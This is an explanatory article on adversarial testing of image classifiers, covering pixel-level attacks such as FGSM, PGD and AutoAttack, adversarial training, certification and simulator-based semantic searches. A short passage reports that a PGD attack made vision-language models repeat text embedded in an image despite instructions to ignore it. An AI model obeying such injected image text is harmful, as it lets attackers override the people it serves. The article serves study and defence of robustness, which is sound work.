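# Semantic adversarial testing in simulation and pixel-level perturbation testing of classifiers

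## What are the two kinds of test?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign". Adversarial testing is the search for pictures that a classifier labels wrongly, and researchers do it in two main ways. A pixel-level test starts from a real image and looks for one that the classifier gets wrong among all the images that differ from it by no more than a very small set amount. A semantic test changes something that a person would mention in describing the scene, such as the angle of a car, the weather or the time of day. It usually relies on a simulator, a program that generates images from these settings.

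Developers train modern classifiers instead of writing their rules by hand. They collect images, attach the correct label to each, and adjust the internal numbers of a neural network until its outputs match the labels. They measure the match with the loss, a number that is small when the output is close to the correct label and large when it is far off. Most classifiers output a probability for every label and pick the label with the highest probability. A common loss for these classifiers, the cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. For example, p = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and p = 0.01 gives about 4.6.

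A classifier misclassifies an image when it gives a wrong label the highest probability. High loss and misclassification are related but not equivalent. With ten labels, a loss below 0.69 means that the correct label has more than half the probability, so the classification is correct. A loss above 2.3 means that the correct label has less than a tenth, so the classification is wrong. Between these values, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine labels. Loss is still more useful for searching because it changes gradually as the image changes, while the predicted label changes abruptly.

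### What a fixed test set misses

Developers measure how good a classifier is by running it on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. The share it gets right is its clean accuracy. For a large test set, this is a good estimate of average performance on images of the same sort, but a classifier with a high average can still fail on particular images.

Ordinary driving data contain very few examples of unusual conditions. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of logs at the robotaxi company Waymo for rare and difficult situations. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then discarded some 70% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original total. A test set of 10,000 images with the same proportions would contain three images of such situations. Getting all three wrong would lower a classifier's accuracy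 by only 0.03 percentage points, too little to notice, and getting all three right would be almost no evidence that it could handle another such situation.

These conditions can be ordinary. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces another driving dataset, counts night-time as rare because 88% of the scenarios in its reference data took place by day. Liu and Feng (2022) named the general problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Most of the available data hold little information about the events that matter for safety, so the amount of data needed grows steeply as those events get rarer. They note that human drivers average about one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

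A bigger test set is of limited help, because no random sample can cover all the possible images of even one object. *Deep Nets* (2018) gives the example of a graphics program that draws a single object and has 13 settings for the camera, lighting, surface texture and so on. If each setting can take 1,000 values, the program can produce 10³⁹ different images, whereas a person sees about 10⁹ in a year. People who collect photographs also control very little of what is in them. For example, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues (2021) write in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* that most datasets leave lighting to chance, and that a dataset that varied it systematically would be very expensive to build and might still miss part of the range.

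So if failures are rare and the space is enormous, it makes sense to stop sampling and go looking for them.

### One search, two allowed sets

Both kinds of test fit the same form. Write f for the classifier, y for the correct label, L for the loss and A for a set of images that the tester is allowed to use. The search is then:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ in A.

If the image with the highest loss is misclassified, the tester has found a failure. Testers seldom need the true maximum, though. Ruiz and colleagues, for instance, stop at any image whose loss passes the threshold for misclassification. The true maximum matters when a tester wants to show that A contains no failures, which is much harder than finding one.

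In a pixel-level test, the allowed set surrounds one real image x:

A = all images x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

To a computer, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes to those numbers. The double bars stand for a norm, a measure of the size of the whole list, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. Two norms cover most of the literature:

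- L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Under an L∞ budget every value in the image may move by up to ε, each independently of the rest.
- L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes. An L2 budget works like a total to spend, a lot on a few pixels or a little on many.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts the pixel-level test in this form, with L∞ as the norm. The usual budgets come from convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for this kind of test, fixes them at 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The L∞ version on CIFAR-10 is the leaderboard's most commonly reported task, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021). The budgets are small because no change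 within them should alter what the picture shows. If x is a picture of a frog, everything in the set is still a picture of a frog, so nobody has to relabel it.

In a semantic test, the allowed set consists of images that a simulator can produce:

A = all images g(ρ) with ρ in an allowed range C.

Here ρ is a list of scene parameters, such as the position of the camera and the direction of the light, and g is the simulator that draws the corresponding image. Ruiz and colleagues use this form for faces. Since a simulator may add some randomness of its own, they maximise the average loss over the images it produces at a given ρ. The correct label is again known without manual labelling, this time because whoever placed a bus in the scene knows that the image shows a bus, unless the settings hide it or make it unrecognisable, which is one reason the choice of C matters.

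The two tests are similar enough that researchers have converted each into the other. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) describes a general search over bounded parameters and obtains the pixel-level test by letting the parameters be the noise added to the pixels. *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from an existing pixel-level method and replaces the perturbation δ with a change to the scene, and x + δ with the redrawn image. It measures the size of the change in the units of the scene parameters, such as degrees of rotation. This test stays close to one starting image, whereas Ruiz and colleagues have no starting image and search the whole parameter range.

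The two tests differ mainly in the set of changes they allow. Pixel-level changes are tiny, but even a thumbnail can be changed in 3,072 independent directions. Semantic changes can be as large as turning noon into midnight, but they usually involve few parameters. For example, Hamdi and colleagues used eight to test a program that detects objects in street scenes. The search methods also differ, mainly because a tester can usually compute how the loss responds to each pixel but often can't compute how it responds to a simulator's parameters.

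### A shift of one pixel

The two sets can be far apart. For example, a 32 by 32 colour image might be black on the left and white on the right, with one sharp vertical edge between them. Moving the edge one pixel to the right turns one column from white to black and leaves the rest unchanged. The column has 32 pixels with three values each, so 96 values change, each by 1, the largest amount possible.

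The L2 size of this change is √96, or about 9.8, roughly 20 times the usual budget of 0.5. Its L∞ size is 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. A person would barely notice the difference between the two images, but a pixel-level test around the first would never get close to the second. Even changing all 3,072 values by the full L∞ budget would produce an L2 size of only about 1.7.

Photographs have softer edges than black against white, but the same thing happens in milder form. When a whole image moves sideways by one pixel, each value changes by the difference between it and its neighbour, so the shift stays within the L∞ budget only if no two neighbouring values differ by more than 8/255. Almost any picture with a visible outline breaks that condition.

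The shift is also about the simplest possible semantic test. Shifman and Weiss (2024) point out in *Lost in Translation* that turning a camera by a small angle has the same effect, because a sliver of the scene leaves the picture on one side and a new sliver enters on the other. The scene parameter is the direction of the camera, and its allowed range has so few values that a tester can try them all. They did this with photographs and several well-known models. For DINOv2, a model trained on a very large image collection, a random one-pixel shift changed the label of about 2.4% of images, and the worst one-pixel shift changed it for about 6.5%. For open-CLIP, another large model, the figures were about 5.6% and 15%. Searching for the worst shift instead of sampling one at random more than doubled the rate of label changes, even with so few shifts to try.

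These numbers are an improvement on the past. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), a one-pixel change chosen in advance, with no search at all, altered the answers of the networks of the day up to 30% of the time. The design of the network matters a good deal too. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), the worst whole-pixel shift cut the accuracy of a small standard model from 70.4% to 50.9%, while a version redesigned to handle shifts kept 69.9%. (Those shifts were cyclic: the pixels that leave on one side come back on the other, which no real camera does.)

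Models that answer questions about pictures have shown the same weakness. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) moved images sideways by 4 to 16 pixels. At least one shift changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 17%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems.

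A pixel-level test can also produce images that a semantic test cannot. It may raise one pixel value by 8/255, lower the next by the same amount and continue in any pattern across the image. No change of camera, light or weather would produce most of those patterns. Neither test's set of images contains the other's, so a classifier could in principle be flawless on one test and poor on the other.

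### Where the two lines of work began

Pixel-level testing is the older of the two. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces attacks of this general type to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to search for such inputs, and one of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They fixed a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, measured in L2, that would make the network give it, whereas the form above fixes a budget and maximises the loss.

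They succeeded on every network and every image they tried, usually with changes that are hard to see. In one experiment, a small network for handwritten digits made no errors on its training images. Changes found by search, with an average size of 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on those images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 5%. Nobody had found these failures by accident because, although they were close to every image, they occupied regions so small that random sampling hardly ever hit them.

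Semantic testing began partly as a criticism of pixel-level testing. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) argued that work on adversarial examples mostly ignored what the images meant and what the surrounding system did with the labels. They used a simulated emergency-braking system to illustrate that some misclassifications in a self-driving car lead to a collision while others make no difference. They wanted testers to change things that plausibly vary in the application, and to judge an error by whether it breaks a requirement on the whole system. They presented this as a matter of priorities, and still thought arbitrary pixel changes worth studying for security. That seems fair, since an attacker can make changes that wouldn't occur naturally.

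Researchers who study pixel-level perturbations never claimed that limiting a perturbation's norm gave a complete test of robustness. Mądry and colleagues called richer notions of visual similarity an important direction for research, and Croce and colleagues described robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

Defining both tests in the same form leaves most of the practical questions open. If a search finds no errors, the classifier may be sound, or the search may have been weak. Someone has to decide which poses and weather a classifier should be expected to handle, and whether a scene that might occur once in a billion miles should count. The definitions alone don't show whether the two tests expose the same defect, or whether a classifier that passes one is more likely to pass the other. A wrong label on a rendered image would lead to an accident only if the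 same error occurred with a real camera and the rest of the vehicle failed to compensate for the error. How much either test can contribute to an argument that a system is safe, and what a regulator should ask for, depends on the answers to these questions.

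## How does pixel-level testing work, and what does its score mean?

A pixel-level test has too many possible images to try one by one. Under the usual L∞ budget, each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 colour image can move up or down by as much as 8/255, or about 0.03. Even if every value moved by exactly that amount, there would be 2³⁰⁷² combinations of ups and downs. Random sampling almost never finds a failure, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits, so a tester needs a way to work out which direction to push each value.

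### Small changes that add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, say "cat" and "dog". It multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

To push a cat picture towards "dog", the tester lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes move it in the same direction, for a total of about 0.96. In general, the score can move by at most ε times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values (here 30.72).

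Suppose instead that the tester flips a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each value. About half the changes push the score up and the other half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The score typically moves by ε times the L2 norm of the weights, or 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072, which is about 0.017. This is roughly 55 times smaller than the worst case, even though each value changes by the same amount.

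For a cat picture with a score of 0.1, moving every value by 1/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.12 and changes the label. A step of 1/255 is the smallest that an ordinary image file can record. Random signs at the full 8/255 would change the label about once in 200 million tries. For steps of equal size, the ratio between the shift from chosen signs and the typical shift from random signs grows with the square root of the number of values. It is about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

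This argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who tested it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst perturbation under an L∞ budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. That budget is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

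### The fast gradient sign method

Near the starting image, a neural network's gradient takes the place of the single list of weights that connects pixels to labels in a linear classifier. The gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers that give how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. Developers already use gradients to train networks, and computing one for an image takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

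The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses it in the obvious way:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. Every value therefore moves by the whole budget in whichever direction raises the loss. For the linear classifier above, this is exactly the worst perturbation. On a small network for handwritten digits, again with a budget of 0.25, the method produced an error rate of 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

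For a network, though, FGSM is a guess based on the slope at one point, and the slope can change along the way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more in the FGSM direction than in random directions. So the linear example shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't accurately describe a network across the whole budget. (Why networks respond so strongly to such changes is a separate and disputed question.) If the slope changes, it makes sense to take smaller steps and recompute the slope after each one.

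### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack, in roughly this form:

1. Start from a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient there, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If any value is now more than ε from its original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest allowed value. (This is the "projection".)
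4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For example, a pixel value of 0.500 in the original image can end anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. With a typical step of 2/255, it can reach either limit in four steps, and it can reverse direction if the gradient changes sign.

Searching more thoroughly for adversarial examples lowers the score substantially. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The model and the perturbation budget were the same in each test, so the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% came entirely from better searching.

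"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested whether a longer search would lower the score much further by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different images, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The paper conjectures that no method relying only on gradients would do much better, though it acknowledges that isolated images with much higher losses might exist. Small differences in loss can still change the score. On handwritten digits, one of the paper's models kept 93.2% accuracy under a single run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

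### Training against the attack

Once a tester can find failures cheaply, a developer can train on them. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

θ stands for the network's internal numbers. The inner maximum is the pixel-level test, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the worst image near each training image instead of the image itself. In practice, the developer takes a batch of images, attacks each with a few steps of PGD, adjusts the network to lower its loss on the attacked versions, and moves on to the next batch. With the usual ten-step attack, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as normal, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer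 and colleagues, 2024).

The quality of the inner search matters here too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on FGSM images and reduced its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, as the linear example would predict. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD.

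Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. The same CIFAR-10 network design reached 95.2% on them with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Small networks trained this way sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label. Still, adversarial training is one of the few defences from that period that later attacks didn't break.

### Why the field needed a standard attack

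Most of the other defences did break. A defence can make failures harder to find without removing any of them. The researcher who proposes a defence usually also runs the attack on it, and has little reason to notice when the attack fails for this reason.

Rounding in the loss calculation can cause this. A network computes a score for each label and then converts the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every prediction the same but makes the probabilities extreme. With two labels and a gap of 5 between their scores, the lower label has a probability of about 0.007. With a gap of 500, its probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the computer rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then rounds to zero as well, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the classifier looks robust even though it is exactly as fragile as before. Researchers call this gradient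 masking.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, dealt with the problem by combining four attacks that fail in different circumstances. They called the combination AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Ordinary PGD needs someone to choose the step size, and a bad choice makes it weak. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best image so far.
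- Auto-PGD with a different loss. This one takes the gap between the scores of the correct label and a wrong one, and divides it by another gap between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 then changes nothing. The attack aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label instead of the highest loss within a budget. It often works even when the gradient of the loss is useless.
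- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 tries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Users don't have to tune anything, which removes one way to run a weak test by accident.

Croce and Hein then retested 49 published models that involved no randomness. All but one did worse than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the first attack, 35.82% under Square Attack and 0% under the other two. Its developers had reported 31.4%. On another model, FAB found no failures, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. A tester who used only one of these attacks could have badly misjudged either model.

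RobustBench, the public leaderboard, adopted AutoAttack as its main test. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while making a prediction, because attacks designed for such a defence often break it. One example is a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of how researchers evaluate robustness, reports that the apparent robustness of this method collapsed once attackers computed the gradients correctly.

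Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it still seems right to treat it as one. Talluri cites a later attack that found more failures than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### What a robust accuracy asserts

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ list has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The model is an adversarially trained network that its developers then modified with a method called MeanSparse. The score means that the model still labelled 7,528 of 10,000 test images correctly after AutoAttack searched for changes to each image, within an L∞ distance of 8/255, that would make the model mislabel it. The model's clean accuracy is 93.6%, so it mislabelled about 640 images without any attack, and the attack made it mislabel roughly 1,830 more.

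Changing any part of that description changes the score. In *MeanSparse* (2024), the same model scored 78.21% under 50 steps of PGD, so it failed on about 290 more images under AutoAttack than under PGD.

The budget makes a much bigger difference. Huang and colleagues tested one of their own CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack under three budgets. Its clean accuracy was 95.13%, and its robust accuracy was 91.74% at an L∞ budget of 2/255, 72.03% at 8/255 and 73.68% at an L2 budget of 0.5. Calling this model "92% robust" or "72% robust" therefore means little without stating the budget. The scores also don't establish whether any of these budgets matches a change that a real attacker could make.

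Testing on a sample of images can also hide differences between models. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a random quarter of the test images and attacks of 40 steps instead of 100. With 2,500 images and a score near 75%, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is about 1.7 percentage points, which is larger than the improvements many papers claim.

Robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on the share of test images that have no failure within the budget. Anyone can check a misclassified image that an attack finds, but when four attacks find nothing, a fifth might still succeed. Better attacks can therefore only lower the score.

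The attack picks the worst perturbation it can find for each image, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of slightly noisy images will fool the model. How often random perturbations cause errors is a separate measure, usually called probabilistic robustness, and *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for it.

### Certificates

To get a lower limit, a tester needs a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. This is easy for the linear classifier, because no perturbation within 8/255 can move the score by more than 0.96. Any cat picture with a score above 0.96 therefore keeps its label.

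Bound propagation extends this reasoning to networks. It starts with the range each pixel value can take, computes the range of every number in the network's first layer, uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the second layer, and so on to the final scores. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score, the image has a certificate.

These ranges are usually too wide. Suppose two numbers in a layer are always equal and each can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but a calculation that tracks only the separate ranges puts it between −2 and 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, until the method can't certify images that are safe. Exact methods avoid the problem but are slow, and in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

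*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a different method, randomised smoothing, which works for a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs. Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of the image, runs the old classifier on each, and returns the most common label. It makes each copy by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

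Suppose that the old classifier gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no perturbation with an L2 size below R can change the new classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

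The guarantee holds because a small perturbation barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The clouds before and after overlap so much that the old classifier's label probabilities can't differ much between them. Cohen and colleagues showed that a perturbation of L2 size d can lower the probability of the top label from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) at worst, where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a perturbation of size 0.5 can reduce the probability from 0.9 to 0.61, so the top label stays the same. At size 0.64, the probability can fall to one half, and the guarantee ends. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the old classifier.

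The certificate holds only with a stated confidence, because the tester cannot compute p_A exactly and has to estimate it from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and its radius is an L2 distance. A radius of 0.64 covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an L2 size of 1.7. The same radius covers L∞ perturbations only up to a little under 3/255.

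Noise also makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5, with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12% with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 44%.

A certificate gives a lower limit on a classifier's true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper limit. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier that had been proven to withstand every perturbation within an L∞ budget of 0.3 on at least 93.32% of test images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between the two figures, provided that the software that checked the proof was correct. Such software can have bugs, and Talluri cites work that found them in three established verification programs. The best CIFAR-10 models have no such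 pair of close limits. Huang and colleagues note that certified defences usually have lower accuracy under attack than adversarially trained models, or take much longer to make a prediction.

### Where the scores stand

Bunzel compared ordinary models with all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench lists. The figures below, except those in the last column, are averages over each list.

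| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% |

Even the model with 75.28% robust accuracy misclassifies 6.4% of unmodified images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. That comparison slightly overstates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unmodified images (clean accuracy), because the ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel matched each robust CIFAR-10 L∞ model with an ordinary model of the same or similar design, the average gap in clean accuracy shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points.

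Most of the recent progress has come from more training data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use diffusion models to generate more. Huang and colleagues list existing methods that reach 55.3% robust accuracy with no generated images, 64.0% with 1 million, 67.3% with 20 million and 71.3% with 50 million. The networks and the length of training also changed, so the extra data doesn't explain the whole gain. Their own method trains the classifier's internal features to resemble those of the image generator. It raised the 71.3% figure to 72.0% and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1%. The resulting model is more accurate than the MeanSparse model on ordinary images but less accurate under attack. The newest CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison date from 2024.

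Larger collections of ordinary images seem to help less. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times more data reduced the attack success rate by about 3 percentage points, and a model ten times larger reduced it by about 13. The attacks were visible changes, such as geometric masks and altered styles, with no limit on the norm, so these results are weak evidence about robustness within a budget of 8/255.

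Letting a model reason for longer before it answers doesn't solve the problem either. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images and found that extra computation when answering mainly helped models already trained against attacks. Explicitly telling a model without such training to ignore the text in an image didn't stop a PGD attack from making the model repeat that text.

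The score also has an upper limit. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 models of different sizes, on different amounts of generated data, and fitted a formula to the results. Their best model reached 73.71%. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and computing power developers use. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's best chips. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the results, and a better training method could make the estimate of the computation needed obsolete.

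The ceiling can be explained by attacks that alter what a picture shows, which the test assumes cannot happen within the budget. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best model got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In some cases it had become a convincing picture of something else. If people would have recognised all the images that the model got right, the average person would score about 90% on the full set, close to the predicted ceiling.

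The study was small, and the researchers did the labelling themselves. But it suggests that a model with perfect judgement would score below 100% on this benchmark, and that training a model to reach 100% would teach it to give wrong answers. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to about 96%, but the gap between them stays at about 17 percentage points.

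## How does a simulator search for scenes that a classifier gets wrong?

A semantic test searches a simulator's scene parameters in a loop:

1. Choose which parameters to vary, such as an object's position and rotation, and set a range for each.
2. Pick values within those ranges and render the image.
3. Run the classifier on the image and compute the loss.
4. Stop if the label is wrong. Otherwise, use the loss to pick new values and render again.

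Search methods differ mainly in how they pick the new values, but a poor simulator can ruin the test whichever method is used. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested whether classifiers recognise familiar objects in unusual positions. They bought about a hundred 3D models of things found in traffic and kept the 30 best. To check the models, they rendered each one in ordinary views and ran Google's Inception-v3 classifier on the images. It labelled 83% of them correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs from ImageNet. If it had labelled only 40% correctly, a wrong label for a tilted bus could easily have been caused by the graphics rather than the bus's position.

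The search varied six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. The textures never changed, and the background was plain, so the classifier couldn't rely on a road to recognise a bus.

### Gradients through the renderer

To find which way to turn a car to raise the loss, a tester can compute the slope of the loss with respect to the car's angle. For each pixel, the tester multiplies how fast the loss rises as the pixel brightens by how fast the pixel brightens as the angle increases, then adds up the products for all the pixels. If one pixel contributes 2 × 0.01, another contributes −1 × 0.03 and the rest contribute nothing, the slope is −0.01 per degree, so the tester should decrease the angle.

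For several parameters at once, the calculation is:

∇_ρ L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL.

The pixel gradient ∇ₓL, which FGSM uses, gives how fast the classifier's loss L changes with each pixel value, and J gives how fast each pixel value changes with each scene parameter. Multiplying them gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the scene parameters. Jain and colleagues use this gradient in FGSM and PGD instead of the pixel gradient.

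The tester can get ∇ₓL from any neural network whose internals are available, but most renderers don't provide J. An ordinary renderer determines which object is in front at each pixel. If a car moves by a hundredth of a pixel, almost every pixel along its outline still shows the same object, but occasionally one jumps from road to car. The slope at the outline is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. A differentiable renderer replaces the jumps with gradual transitions, which makes the slope useful.

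Jain and colleagues applied this to computer-generated street scenes. They used neural networks to convert each image into a description of the scene, changed the description, and used another network to redraw the image. They targeted SqueezeDet, an object detector, which is a program that draws a labeled box around each object in an image. They measured its performance by mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

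When the car's colour, position, angle and shape, the weather, and the foliage were each changed separately, the detector scored between 98.2 and 99.7, about the same as its 99.4 on unmodified images. Changing position, angle and shape together lowered the score to 65.9, so testing one change at a time would have missed this drop. These results come from only 50 images for each combination, but a run with 882 images gave a similar drop, from 86.0 to 57.8.

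Image quality limited the search. The images became unintelligible after more than six steps, and large steps could distort a car until it no longer looked like a vehicle. Three people therefore inspected the images to choose a step size for each parameter. The single changes may have looked harmless partly because the chosen steps were small.

### Searching without gradients

A tester who can't differentiate the simulator can still estimate the slope by rendering the scene twice, with one parameter slightly higher and then slightly lower:

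slope ≈ [L(ρ + h/2) − L(ρ − h/2)] / h.

The method of finite differences works with any simulator, but it takes two renders for every parameter at every step. Alcorn and colleagues wrote each angle as a sine and a cosine, which turned their six parameters into nine, so each step took 18 renders. Applying the method to every pixel value of a 32 by 32 colour image would take 6,144 classifier runs per step.

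Random search doesn't estimate a slope at all. It picks new values from the whole range each time and keeps the best.

Alcorn and colleagues compared random search and finite differences with gradients from a differentiable renderer. The classifier mislabelled about 97% of random poses, so finding any failure was too easy to distinguish the methods. Instead, each method had to produce specific wrong labels, chosen as the 50 that random poses of each object had produced most often. Every attempt started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 iterations. The median success rate was 78% for random search, 92% for finite differences and 32% for the differentiable renderer.

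Finite differences had an advantage in this comparison because each of its iterations takes 18 renders, while an iteration of random search takes one. With equal numbers of renders, the gap might shrink or disappear. The 32% figure isn't directly comparable with the others either, partly because the differentiable renderer drew poorer images. But its gradients were also very noisy, and it was several orders of magnitude slower than the ordinary renderer. With only six parameters, a crude search with a fast renderer worked better than analytic gradients from the differentiable one. This was an early differentiable renderer, though, so the result is weak evidence about later ones.

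### A learned search for failing faces

With 62 parameters, one step of finite differences would take 124 renders. Ruiz and colleagues used a method that needs only the loss and can work with any number of renders per step. They tested face verification, in which a network classifies two pictures as showing the same person or different people. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers and compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For their main network, a similarity below 0.298 meant "different people".

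The simulator was FLAME, a 3D model of the human head built from 3,800 scans. Its shape parameters control how heads differ between people (the first two roughly control the height and width of the face), and it has a movable jaw, neck and eyes. A separate model supplies the skin texture. The tester also controls expression, lighting and camera position. To make a test case, the simulator draws the same head twice, once from the front and once from the side. Both pictures use the same shape and texture, so the correct answer is always "same person".

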